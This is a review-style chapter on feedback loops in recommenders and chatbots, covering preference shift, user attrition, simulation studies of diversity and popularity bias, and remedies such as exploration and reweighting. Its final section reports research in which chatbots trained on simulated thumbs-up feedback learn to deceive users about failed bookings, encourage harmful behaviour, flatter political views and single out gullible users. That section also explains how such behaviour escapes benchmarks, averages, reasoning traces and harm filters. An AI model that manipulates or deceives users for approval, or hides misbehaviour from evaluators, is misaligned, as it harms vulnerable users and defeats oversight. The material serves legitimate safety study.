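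A random feed is not neutral either. It reflects whatever producers supply, and in the model by Jiang and colleagues even random recommendations slowly drive interests to extremes. Using it as a baseline could also penalise improvement. If good recommendations teach someone to enjoy jazz, the change counts as a departure from both baselines. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the penalty will therefore fall on some harmless systems. It is even less clear what the equivalent of a random recommender would be for a chatbot. One could compare users with people who have no chatbot, but that would also count ordinary learning from the chatbot's answers as a shift.

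The penalised objective adds engagement to the value of the same choices under each baseline, with equal weights. The tests used simulated users whose choices became more predictable, and therefore more engaging, in certain regions of taste. The short-sighted systems maximised immediate reward, while the long-term systems maximised reward over the whole interaction.

| System | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
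|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system achieved the most engagement, but its users' choices had no value when judged by their earlier preferences. The short-sighted system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by 30%. The gains in the other two columns show that training achieved its objective, but they are not independent evidence that users were better off, because the objective includes those measures.

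These figures come from training and evaluation with full access to the simulated users. With only the learned model of users, the estimates put the unpenalised long-term system's combined score at 8.91, when it was really 6.33, but still ranked the penalised system higher. Real preferences are harder to check because no log contains them. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately chose a setting in which long-term training would shift tastes.

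### When badly served users leave

Even if nobody's preferences change, the audience can. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service whose users belong to several groups. The service does not know who belongs to which. In each round it trains on its current users, and the fraction of a group that stays falls as the group's average loss rises:

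users next round = current users × fraction who stay + new arrivals

One of their examples has two groups, A and B, which want the values −1 and +1. The values might stand for how blunt or gentle a chatbot should be, if it must use the same tone with everyone. A user's loss is the squared distance between the chosen value and the one they want, and the fraction of each group that stays is exp(−loss). Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it chooses the average of what current users want.

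Suppose the service starts with 1,100 users in group A and 900 in group B, and 100 people from each group join every round. B makes up 45% of users, so the service chooses −0.10. Group A's loss is (−1 + 0.10)² = 0.81 and group B's is (1 + 0.10)² = 1.21. The service keeps 44% of A and 30% of B. After the new arrivals, it has 589 users from A and 368 from B, and retrains on them.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Chosen value | Loss for A | Loss for B | Stay in A | Stay in B |
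|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 900 | 45% | −0.10 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 44% | 30% |
| 1 | 589 | 368 | 38% | −0.23 | 0.59 | 1.51 | 55% | 22% |
| 2 | 426 | 181 | 30% | −0.40 | 0.36 | 1.97 | 70% | 14% |
| 3 | 399 | 125 | 24% | −0.52 | 0.23 | 2.32 | 80% | 10% |

New members of B keep arriving, so the group never disappears, but its share keeps falling towards zero as A grows. The average loss falls from 0.99 in round 0 to 0.73 in round 3, so a company that watches only the average would think its product was improving.

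If both groups started with 1,000 users, the service would choose 0 and each group would have a loss of 1. The two groups would then settle at 158 users each. This is a stable point, but a small random imbalance is enough to upset it. For a symmetric case with K groups and a strongly convex loss, Hashimoto and colleagues show that the balance is unstable if

ρ > K(1 − ν) / |ν′|

Here ν is the fraction of users who stay at the balanced point, and |ν′| is how quickly that fraction falls as loss rises. The quantity ρ measures how strongly a change in the mix of users shifts loss from one group to another. In the example, ρ is 4, while ν and |ν′| are both 0.37, which makes the right-hand side 3.4. The balance is therefore unstable, and a small gap between the groups grows by about 10% per round.

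More departures do not always worsen the imbalance. If the fraction who stay were exp(−2 × loss), only 14% would remain at the balanced point and the right-hand side would be 6.4. Equal numbers of newcomers from each group would then replace most users each round and restore the balance. The imbalance grows when enough people stay to carry it forward and those who leave come disproportionately from the smaller group. The correction from newcomers would weaken if they also avoided a service with a bad reputation among people like them.

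### Training for the worst-served group

Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising a worst-case loss instead of the average loss. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, uses the highest average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original. The company chooses the smallest group share it wants to protect, α, and the allowed distance, a chi-squared divergence, is then set to (1/α − 1)². The worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group with that share or more, so keeping it low protects all such groups without anyone having to identify them. In practice, training minimises the average of (loss − η)² over all examples, counting those with a loss below a threshold η as zero.

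In the two-group example, if the set is wide enough to include each group on its own, the method chooses 0 in every round. Both groups then lose users at the same rate, and B's share rises from 45% to 49% in three rounds instead of falling to 24%.

The researchers also tested the objective on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. A thousand crowd workers each typed ten tweets from one of the two sets. When African-American English was the minority in the training data, worst-case training raised median satisfaction among workers typing those tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The fraction of them willing to continue rose from 0.70 to 0.85, while both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English. The researchers surveyed workers after only one task and used the answers to simulate later rounds. They also assigned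 the tweets instead of recruiting people who spoke each dialect.

Worst-case training can hurt the majority much more. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared the two objectives on synthetic data in which the majority made up 80% of the data and no single linear rule fit both groups. After 30 rounds, average-loss training was 89% accurate for the majority and 54% for the minority, while worst-case training was 69% accurate for the majority and 67% for the minority. Overall accuracy was 83% with average-loss training and 68% with worst-case training. They also prove that repeated worst-case training converges under a condition like that of Perdomo and colleagues, ωεL < γ, where ω limits how much more the worst-case data move than the actual data. But people in their model respond only by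 changing their features and never leave, so the result does not show that the method keeps users from leaving.

Worst-case training also gives more weight to errors and deliberate sabotage in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues note that a cluster of bad data with high loss can look just like a badly served minority.

### Users who choose among several services

People who leave one service often go to another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that shift their time towards whichever service has lower loss for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. A group can also be a type of task. If one language model is better at creative writing and another at homework, each may receive more of the prompts it already handles well.

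In this model, users' total loss never rises, either when users move to a service that suits them better or when a service fits its current users more closely. The model implies that in a stable outcome each group generally uses only one service. The exception is a group divided among services that are equally good and already ideal for it, but a small change in losses can upset that division.

With two services, the same tendency that drove group B out of the single service in the earlier example gives B its own service. If both services choose 0 and each has half of each group, a slight imbalance grows until one service chooses −1 for group A and the other chooses +1 for group B. Both groups' losses fall from 1 to 0.

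However, competition does not help everyone. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues started with two services and repeatedly split one in two. Total loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off after a new service appeared. The market can also settle on a division of users that is much worse than the best one, and even the best division can leave a very small group badly served.

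*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) adds loyalty to the model. Each user picks a habitual platform with probability τ, and otherwise picks the platform with the lowest loss for that user. The paper proves that when τ is at least one half, there are markets in which some platform ends up with arbitrarily high loss over the whole population, although a single model could have served everyone well. That platform learns only from its existing users, becomes less useful to others, and so never collects the data it would need to improve for them.

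Whether specialisation is harmful depends partly on whose loss one counts. Dean and colleagues count the loss people experience on the services they use, while Narang and colleagues test each model on everyone. In the two-group example, each specialised service has a loss of 0 on its own users and 4 on the other group, for an average of 2 over the population. A single compromise service averages 1. The average of 2 matters if one service closes and its users have to switch.

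As a remedy, Narang and colleagues propose that a service query its rivals' models and train partly on their answers, as language-model developers do when they train one model on another's outputs. They prove that this limits the loss over the whole population if the rivals are informative enough, for instance if the service queries a known market leader or if most of its rivals perform well for everyone. If the rivals have specialised too, their answers may be wrong for the users the service is missing.

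## Simulations of recommenders retrained on their own logs

Theoretical models usually reduce a recommender to a few equations. To study real ranking algorithms with thousands of items, researchers run them on simulated users, add the simulated choices to the log and retrain.

### The parts of a simulation

A simulation of this kind needs a model of how users choose, a recommender, an adoption rate and a retraining schedule. The adoption rate is the probability that a user picks a recommended item instead of choosing independently. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, combine these parts as follows:

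1. They train a recommender on the first few months of people's real purchases or listening.
2. On each simulated day, every user makes as many choices as the real person made on that date.
3. With a probability equal to the adoption rate, the user picks from the 20 items that the recommender scores highest for them, and favours those with higher scores.
4. Otherwise the user picks from a separate set of items. Of these, 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are new to the user.
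5. At the end of each month, the researchers retrain the recommender on the log, which now includes the simulated choices.

The simulation runs for 24 months. An adoption rate of 0 means the recommender has no influence, and a rate of 1 means users consume only what it recommends.

Researchers then measure how consumption has changed. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is, and collective diversity is how widely the whole population's consumption spreads across items. A common measure of both is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is even and approaches 1 when one item out of many accounts for nearly all of it. A higher coefficient means less diversity. Someone who has bought three products four times each has a coefficient of 0, while someone who has bought one product ten times and two others once each has a coefficient of 0.5.

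Homogenisation means users' behaviour becomes more alike. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each seen ten films, with five in common, their index is 5/15, or 0.33.

### Homogenisation in an artificial community

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated 100 users without real data. Ten new items arrived each round, and every user picked one item they had not picked before. Each item had a fixed utility, or value, for each user, and users could foresee 98% of it on average. To account for an item's position in the list, users multiplied its foreseen utility by n^−0.8, where n was the position. An item in tenth place therefore had to look 6.3 times as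 good as the top item before a user would choose it over that item. The simulation used this position factor instead of an adoption rate.

Four of the recommenders used standard methods. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to users' tastes, and one used the choices of a user's social contacts. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and item and predicts interest from how well they match. For comparison, Chaney and colleagues added a random recommender and an ideal one that knew every user's true utilities. People with similar tastes should make similar choices, so only similarity beyond the ideal recommender's level suggests a problem.

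When Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. When they retrained every round for 90 rounds, all four standard methods made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, and the difference kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who lost more utility relative to the ideal had generally become more similar to their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most because a simple model represents them poorly. Since utilities were fixed, users' behaviour changed but their preferences did not.

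The result depends on how users are paired. Researchers at Princeton repeated the simulation with *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, and ran 400 trials per algorithm instead of ten. Chaney and colleagues had paired each user with whoever the recommender currently represented as most similar, so the pairs could change at every retraining. In *Simulation as Experiment* (2021), Winecoff, Sun and colleagues changed one line of code to pair users by their true preferences instead. With those pairs, matrix factorisation and attribute matching made users *less* alike than the ideal recommender did.

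Both ways of pairing users are reasonable. Chaney's measure shows whether users whom the system treats as similar converge, and the alternative shows whether users with similar tastes do. A system that misjudges similarity could push together users with different tastes while separating those who share a taste.

### Popularity bias in film recommendations

Chen and colleagues define popularity bias as recommending popular items even more often than their popularity warrants. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, tested whether retraining worsens this bias. They began with MovieLens 1M, which contains 1,000,209 ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, simulated which recommended films people picked, generated ratings for those films and added them to the data. Simulated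 users were more likely to pick films near the top of a list. They never chose films independently of the recommendations, so the adoption rate was effectively 1.

The simulation compared three algorithms. MostPopular recommends the same popular films to everyone, except those a person has already seen. UserKNN bases a person's recommendations on the 50 users whose ratings are most similar to theirs. BPR is a form of matrix factorisation that learns to rank each person's rated films ahead of their unrated ones. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, while the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. These changes were fastest with BPR, although its recommendations had initially covered a fairly large share of the catalogue.

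If a recommender's log has D interactions, and users add K more with items that are on average θ more popular than those already logged, the log's average popularity rises by Kθ/(D + K). With a million interactions, 10,000 additions and a θ of 200, the increase is about 2. The next recommender trains on this log, so it recommends slightly more popular items. This assumes that θ is always positive, so it explains how an existing bias accumulates but not where it comes from.

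Mansoury and colleagues also compared men with women, who made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. The mix of genres in women's records moved further from its starting point than men's did, and it moved towards the initial average of the whole population. The researchers attribute this to men's larger share of the data. But women also had shorter histories, averaging 144 ratings each against men's 174, so adding the same number of films would change their mix more in any case. The changes are in the system's records of people, as the researchers point out, and do not show that anyone's taste has changed.

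The simulated ratings are another weakness. The published formula adds the user's average rating, the film's average multiplied by the standard deviation of the user's ratings, and noise. A user with an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1 would rate a film with an average of 3.5 at about 7.1, which the method caps at 5. Unless the program rescaled the averages first, most simulated ratings would be 5. This would affect UserKNN but not the other two algorithms, which do not use rating values.

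### The diversity paradox

Several studies have found that recommenders increase individual diversity while reducing collective diversity, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose one person buys tea, another buys coffee and a third buys juice. If a recommender leads all three to buy coffee and vitamins instead, each person buys two products rather than one, but the group as a whole buys two rather than three.

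Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this pattern in simulated Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. They tested seven recommenders and compared the results at different adoption rates after 24 months. Full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by 11% to 35% compared with no adoption, depending on the recommender. With LightGCN, which uses the network of links between users and items, collective diversity fell by 28% and the average similarity between users more than doubled. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of the seven, increased individual diversity the most, but it left collective diversity about the same and made users less alike. The heaviest and middling buyers accounted for most of the added variety, while the lightest tenth hardly changed.

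The 2026 study used eight recommenders and two datasets. After filtering, the Amazon data covered 1,021 users and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm music-listening data covered 366 users and 9,254 artists. At the end of the simulation, individual diversity was again higher at higher adoption rates. The effect was strong on Last.fm but slight on Amazon, where some recommenders reduced individual diversity at intermediate adoption rates.

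Collective diversity on Amazon fell as adoption rose. Under SpectralCF, another network-based method, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In an initial test, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the items, or about 25, so users who relied on it had few to choose from. ItemKNN, which recommends items that often occur in the same histories, covered 61% and caused much less concentration. On Last.fm, collective diversity changed little. SpectralCF made individual listening more even there, but mainly because people redistributed their listening among artists they already knew.

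Barlacchi and colleagues also found that individual diversity fell over the 24 months in both data sets and at every adoption rate. The invented figures below show how this fits with the end-of-run result.

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini, month 1 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

At full adoption, the coefficient rises from 0.28 to 0.48 over the two years, so people's consumption becomes narrower. In month 24, however, the coefficient is lower at higher adoption rates, which suggests that recommendations broaden consumption. The 2025 study compared individual diversity only at the end of the simulation, so it found that diversity increases with adoption but not that it declines over time.

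In the simulation, people who followed recommendations ended up with less varied consumption than they started with, but generally more varied than if they had ignored the recommendations. The decline over time also occurred at an adoption rate of 0, so the recommender cannot be its only cause. Comparing adoption rates in the same month isolates the recommender's influence, since the other rules are identical. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the apparent increase in individual diversity illusory.

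Part of the decline may come from the rules for independent choice, under which popular items attract a user more strongly the more uneven that user's past consumption is. Unevenness can therefore reinforce itself without any recommender. The measure may also contribute if it covers each user's whole history, as its definition suggests. For example, someone who always makes half their purchases in one category and divides the rest equally among ten others might have counts of 2, 1 and 1 after four purchases, for a coefficient of 0.17. After 40 purchases, the counts would be 20 in the main category and 2 in each of the others, for a coefficient of 0.41, though the person's taste has not changed.

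### Dependence on the assumed user

These simulations start with real histories, but a formula generates every choice after that. In the formula Barlacchi and colleagues use for independent choices, an item's appeal depends on its overall popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise. The formula has no term for how well an item suits a particular person, so personal taste enters only through the person's past favourites among the available items. In their 2025 paper, they acknowledge that the model leaves out price, brand loyalty and the search for novelty, and that it needs checking against long-term data from real users.

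Simulations that make other assumptions about users reach different conclusions. In *Deconstructing the filter bubble* (2020), Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar assume that users differ in how much risk they accept, and that trying one item changes their beliefs about other items. Winecoff and colleagues explain that such users narrow their own consumption without a recommender, and that recommendations prevent this but make users more alike. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, interest can grow with each click, and the recommender changes how fast interests narrow. Winecoff and colleagues warn that these simulations also differ in their algorithms, items and measures, so one cannot tell which difference explains the disagreement. Barlacchi and colleagues cite Zeng, Fang and Si (2020), who found that the choice of behavioural model significantly altered predictions about diversity.

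The data are also small and old by the standards of current services. The Last.fm records date from 2006 to 2008 and the Amazon purchases from 2018 to 2020. The Amazon items appear to be categories such as coffee, so the data would not show a switch between brands. Barlacchi and colleagues kept only people who were active for at least three months of each year, which excludes many who gave up on the service and makes the data unsuitable for studying population shift. Chaney and colleagues add that MovieLens itself recommends films based on users' ratings, so a simulation that starts from its data uses a log that a recommender has already influenced.

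### Random exploration

One remedy is to reserve a small share of recommendations, say 1%, for items chosen at random from the whole catalogue. Engineers mark the responses to these items in the log, then train on them or use them to test a model trained on the rest. Because every item had the same chance of appearing, the marked responses do not depend on what earlier models predicted.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes two users, one who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to show both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. It therefore keeps recommending dramas, receives more high ratings and treats the two as having the same taste. Showing both users a random science fiction film would reveal the difference, since only the second would rate it highly.

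Showing items at random means users see more items they do not want, which Chen and colleagues say harms the user experience and the company's profit. It also yields little information about each item in a large catalogue. On a service the size of Kuaishou, making 1% of interactions random would give each item about five random responses a day from the entire population. That might be enough to identify a widely liked video, but it would provide almost no information about which users like it.

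Exploration fails for items excluded from the random draw. If engineers randomise only the final ranking, for example, users never see videos that the retrieval model doesn't fetch. Users' responses to randomly shown items also reflect their current tastes, including any changes that earlier recommendations caused.

### Reweighting logged responses

The other remedy corrects the log after the fact by giving more weight to responses that were unlikely to be collected. Whenever the system shows an item, it records p, the probability that it would show that item to that user. During retraining, engineers divide the model's error on each response by p:

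estimated average error = (1/N) × sum of (error / p)

Here N is the number of possible pairings of a user with an item, and the sum covers the responses in the log.

Suppose 1,000 people visit a site that shows each of them one of two films, the drama with probability 0.9 and the science fiction film with probability 0.1. The log has about 900 responses to the drama and 100 to the science fiction film. If the model's average error is 0.1 for the drama and 0.5 for the science fiction film, its average error on the log is 0.14. Reweighting counts each response to the drama 1.11 times and each response to the science fiction film 10 times. The estimate becomes (900 × 0.1/0.9 + 100 × 0.5/0.1) / 2,000 = 0.30, the average if everyone had responded to both films.

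Krauth and colleagues model a system that retrains repeatedly, in which past responses affect new recommendations only through the system's latest estimates of what users like. They show that it is therefore enough to use the probability of showing the item given those estimates, which a company can in principle calculate from its own system.

Reweighting fails for items that had no chance of being shown, because the log contains no responses to them. A recommender that always shows its highest-scoring items never shows the others, so reweighting requires some exploration. The system can still favour promising items, as long as every item has some chance of appearing and engineers know what that chance was.

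Many services also never recommend the same item to a user twice, so p falls to zero after the first showing. For these cases, Krauth and colleagues' method, CAFL, uses the user's response from an earlier round, when the item could still appear. This works only if the user would respond the same way in both rounds. If recommendations shift preferences, the earlier response may be out of date, though Krauth and colleagues suggest that modeling how tastes change over time could help.

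Even when p is never zero, the estimates can be very noisy. If p is 0.001, a single response counts 1,000 times, and a log of 1,000 visits has a 37% chance of containing no response to the item. An error in p also distorts the result, and p may be hard to calculate in a large service where several models jointly decide what each user sees.

In simulations, CAFL improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did, and it could reduce homogenisation caused by the feedback loop. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that reweighting could both raise utility and reduce homogenisation. Both tests used simulated users, so they do not show whether the benefits would outweigh the noise on a live service.

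## Laboratory training of chatbots on simulated user feedback

Researchers can study feedback effects in chatbots without exposing anyone to the resulting answers. They use a second language model to simulate the user, train a real chatbot on the simulated ratings, and observe how its answers change. The simulated user is a language model because it has to react to text, whereas a simulated recommender user only has to choose items, which a formula can do.

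### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such an experiment, which they first released in November 2024. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot answers users in a new batch of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, had written about 128,000 opening situations for this purpose.
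2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 gives 8.4.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that means ten of each.
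4. The researchers train the chatbot on these examples and start again with the updated version.

The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad, the form in which companies usually receive user feedback. Many other methods need two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. KTO makes answers like those marked good more likely and answers like those marked bad less likely. The marks don't show why a user liked an answer, so an answer that pleased the user by deceiving them counts the same as one that helped.

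The experiment covered four settings. At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning the chatbot could get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger | Support for the harmful behaviour | Appropriate advice | Encouragement, sometimes with practical tips |
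| Booking help: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | Usually admits the problem | Claims success, ignores the error or talks the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions: a user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | The user takes the step and enjoys it | Mostly appropriate, with some exceptions | Leaves out the risks, and users take the step far more often |
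| Political questions: the wording hints at the user's views | Agreement | Already fairly sycophantic | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In a therapy conversation, the trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from her workplace to pay for gambling, and suggested how she could avoid detection. In follow-up tests, the rate of harmful behaviour reached 100% on the most serious therapy topics, where the original model had behaved almost entirely safely.

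The chatbot's answers vary at random, and the slightly more approving ones get better ratings. KTO makes such answers more likely, so the next round starts from a slightly more approving chatbot, whose most approving answers go further still. Manipulative strategies can develop this way without KTO searching for them. An alternative method that trained only on the best conversations produced similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the behaviour isn't specific to KTO.

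Krueger and colleagues had worried about systems that change users now to score better later. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, chatbots could learn harmful behavior without such foresight, because most of the harmful answers earned a good rating immediately. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. With up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

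### When only 2% of users are gameable

In real conversations about addiction or anger, many people would prefer honest advice to approval, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy-talk users into two groups. Gameable users rewarded only support for the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded appropriate advice. Each conversation opened with a memory profile of the user's history and character traits, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

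Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers and to treat everyone else normally. The researchers illustrated this with two profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, that differed only in his character traits. The chatbot encouraged the independent Mateo to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff were incompetent and that he should assert his dominance.

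Some invented ratings show why training favours this. Suppose that gameable users give a harmful answer 9 and an appropriate one 3, while other users give them 2 and 8. With 2% gameable users, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone appropriate answers | 7.90 |
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 2.14 |
| Gives harmful answers only to gameable users | 8.02 |

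A chatbot that can tell gameable users from others does better by treating the groups differently, however few gameable users there are, whereas one that cannot would do best by answering everyone appropriately.

In a post about the study *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. Similarly, 2% of a million rated conversations would supply 20,000 examples, which might be enough. The researchers found that changing the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how harmfully the chatbot treated them.

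Because a label such as "gullible" might give the answer away, Williams and colleagues tried other cues in populations where half the users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in whether users liked red or blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. The chatbot also learned the behaviour without profiles when users' first messages differed clearly. When the differences were subtle, it struggled after one message but did better after two. It could still learn from the second message when the first messages were identical, though it made more mistakes. In these two harder conditions, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

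Subtle cues would probably work less well if only 2% of users were gameable. With the invented ratings above, a harmful answer raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half the users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them is enough. At 2%, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The profiles in the 2% experiment provided a cue that strong, but real conversations might not.

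### Why averages and standard tests miss it

In the example with invented ratings, targeting raises the average from 7.90 to 8.02, so a company that tracked satisfaction would see a small improvement. If only the gameable 2% receive harmful answers, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none. On a general-purpose chatbot where one conversation in a hundred resembles therapy, one conversation in 5,000 would contain harmful answers.

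Williams and colleagues also ran the trained models on three public tests, where higher scores are worse. Sycophancy-Answers measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. Sycophancy-Feedback measures whether the chatbot's comments on a poem, argument or solution change when the user claims to like it or to have written it. RealToxicityPrompts measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic.

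| Model | Sycophancy-Answers | Sycophancy-Feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original on all three tests. The booking model, which had learned to deceive users about failed bookings, scored the same as before. The quiz questions and poems in the tests do not resemble a failed booking, and the prompts contain no profile of a gullible user. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular cue, although nobody planted this one. In replies to readers of the post, the researchers guessed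 that the scores would be much worse if each test prompt included the cue. A company could add the cues only if it knew, or could guess, which ones its chatbot had learned.

The learned behaviour carried over to some situations outside the training data. For instance, a model trained to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings. Poor generalisation therefore does not fully explain the good scores.

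Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not reliably expose the problem either. Williams and colleagues prompted the trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning occasionally described exploiting the user, but much more often it justified the harmful answer as good for the user. In one test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die after taking methamphetamine. The reasoning still dismissed the doctors as wrong and recommended the drug. Such detailed explanations required an unusually insistent prompt, so they may not reveal what produced the answers.

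### Adding safety data and filtering conversations

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of human preferences, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split each comparison into a good and a bad example. The added data reduced harm slightly in some settings but had little effect overall, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

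Adding HH-RLHF safety examples to the training did improve the test scores, however. In therapy talk, the resulting model scored 0.06 on Sycophancy-Answers, 0.24 on Sycophancy-Feedback and 0.04 on toxicity, all well below the original model's scores, but it still behaved harmfully with users. This is probably because the safety examples resemble the test prompts more than the therapy conversations, so the model could learn to answer each kind of prompt in the way training rewarded. A company relying on these tests would wrongly conclude that the safety examples had solved the problem.

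The other remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a simple instruction to identify harm, a longer list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected answers as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the more successful versions did not add up when they were combined.

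In booking help, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival and wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the original model mentioned a technical problem. The model trained without a filter invented dates and a price. The one trained with a filter agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This answer is harder to recognise as manipulation, and the user may never learn that the tool failed. GPT-4o-mini missed many such cases even though it was given the error and told that hiding one was deceptive.

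Filtering failed differently in therapy talk and political questions, where GPT-4o-mini removed most of the harmful conversations but the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers think the chatbot extrapolated from borderline examples. Suppose a user wants to start smoking again. "Please talk to your doctor" and "talk to your doctor, but you know yourself best" might both pass the filter. If the second consistently gets better ratings, training pushes the chatbot towards approval, and it may go further than any example it was trained on. To prevent this, a company would have to correct the ratings of acceptable answers as well as remove the unacceptable ones.

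In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll compared such fixes to whack-a-mole. Each filter removes one form of manipulation, but the ratings still reward others. An audience member asked whether a company could detect gameable users and exclude their feedback. Carroll thought this might be possible, since the trained model's reasoning sometimes identified the trait that made a user gameable, but he had not worked out how. Excluding those users' feedback would not help with bookings, because no user can see the error.

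### How far the results extend to real chatbots

The main objection is that the feedback came from language models, not people. Some conditions were also artificial, because the booking tool always failed and risky actions consistently led to better ratings. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and that measuring how often it does would require tests in real use. They also argue that if a small minority of users is enough to produce the behaviour, it doesn't matter that most people give better feedback than the simulated users.

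That argument depends on the minority giving consistent feedback. The gameable users in the simulation always rewarded support for what they wanted to do, and rewarded nothing else. A real person with an addiction might approve of encouragement one day and resent it the next, or give no feedback at all. More data could overcome some of this noise, but the experiment doesn't show how much would be needed.

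Williams and colleagues did not use real participants because repeatedly deploying and retraining a model would be expensive, and exposing people to harmful advice could be unethical. They cite instead a user study by Wen and co-authors (2024), in which training on human ratings made models better at misleading the raters about factual and coding answers. They expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a chatbot usually has no information about its raters in training but may have a great deal about a user.

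An eight-billion-parameter model may not be representative, but the researchers also found that training on gameable feedback produced harmful behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current chatbots. A more capable model might recognise susceptible users from subtler cues, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a later paper on a related threat, found that a small amount of deliberately malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread incorrect information through a model's answers. This supports the idea that a minority's ratings can have a large effect, but the paper does not test whether a chatbot learns to single out vulnerable people.

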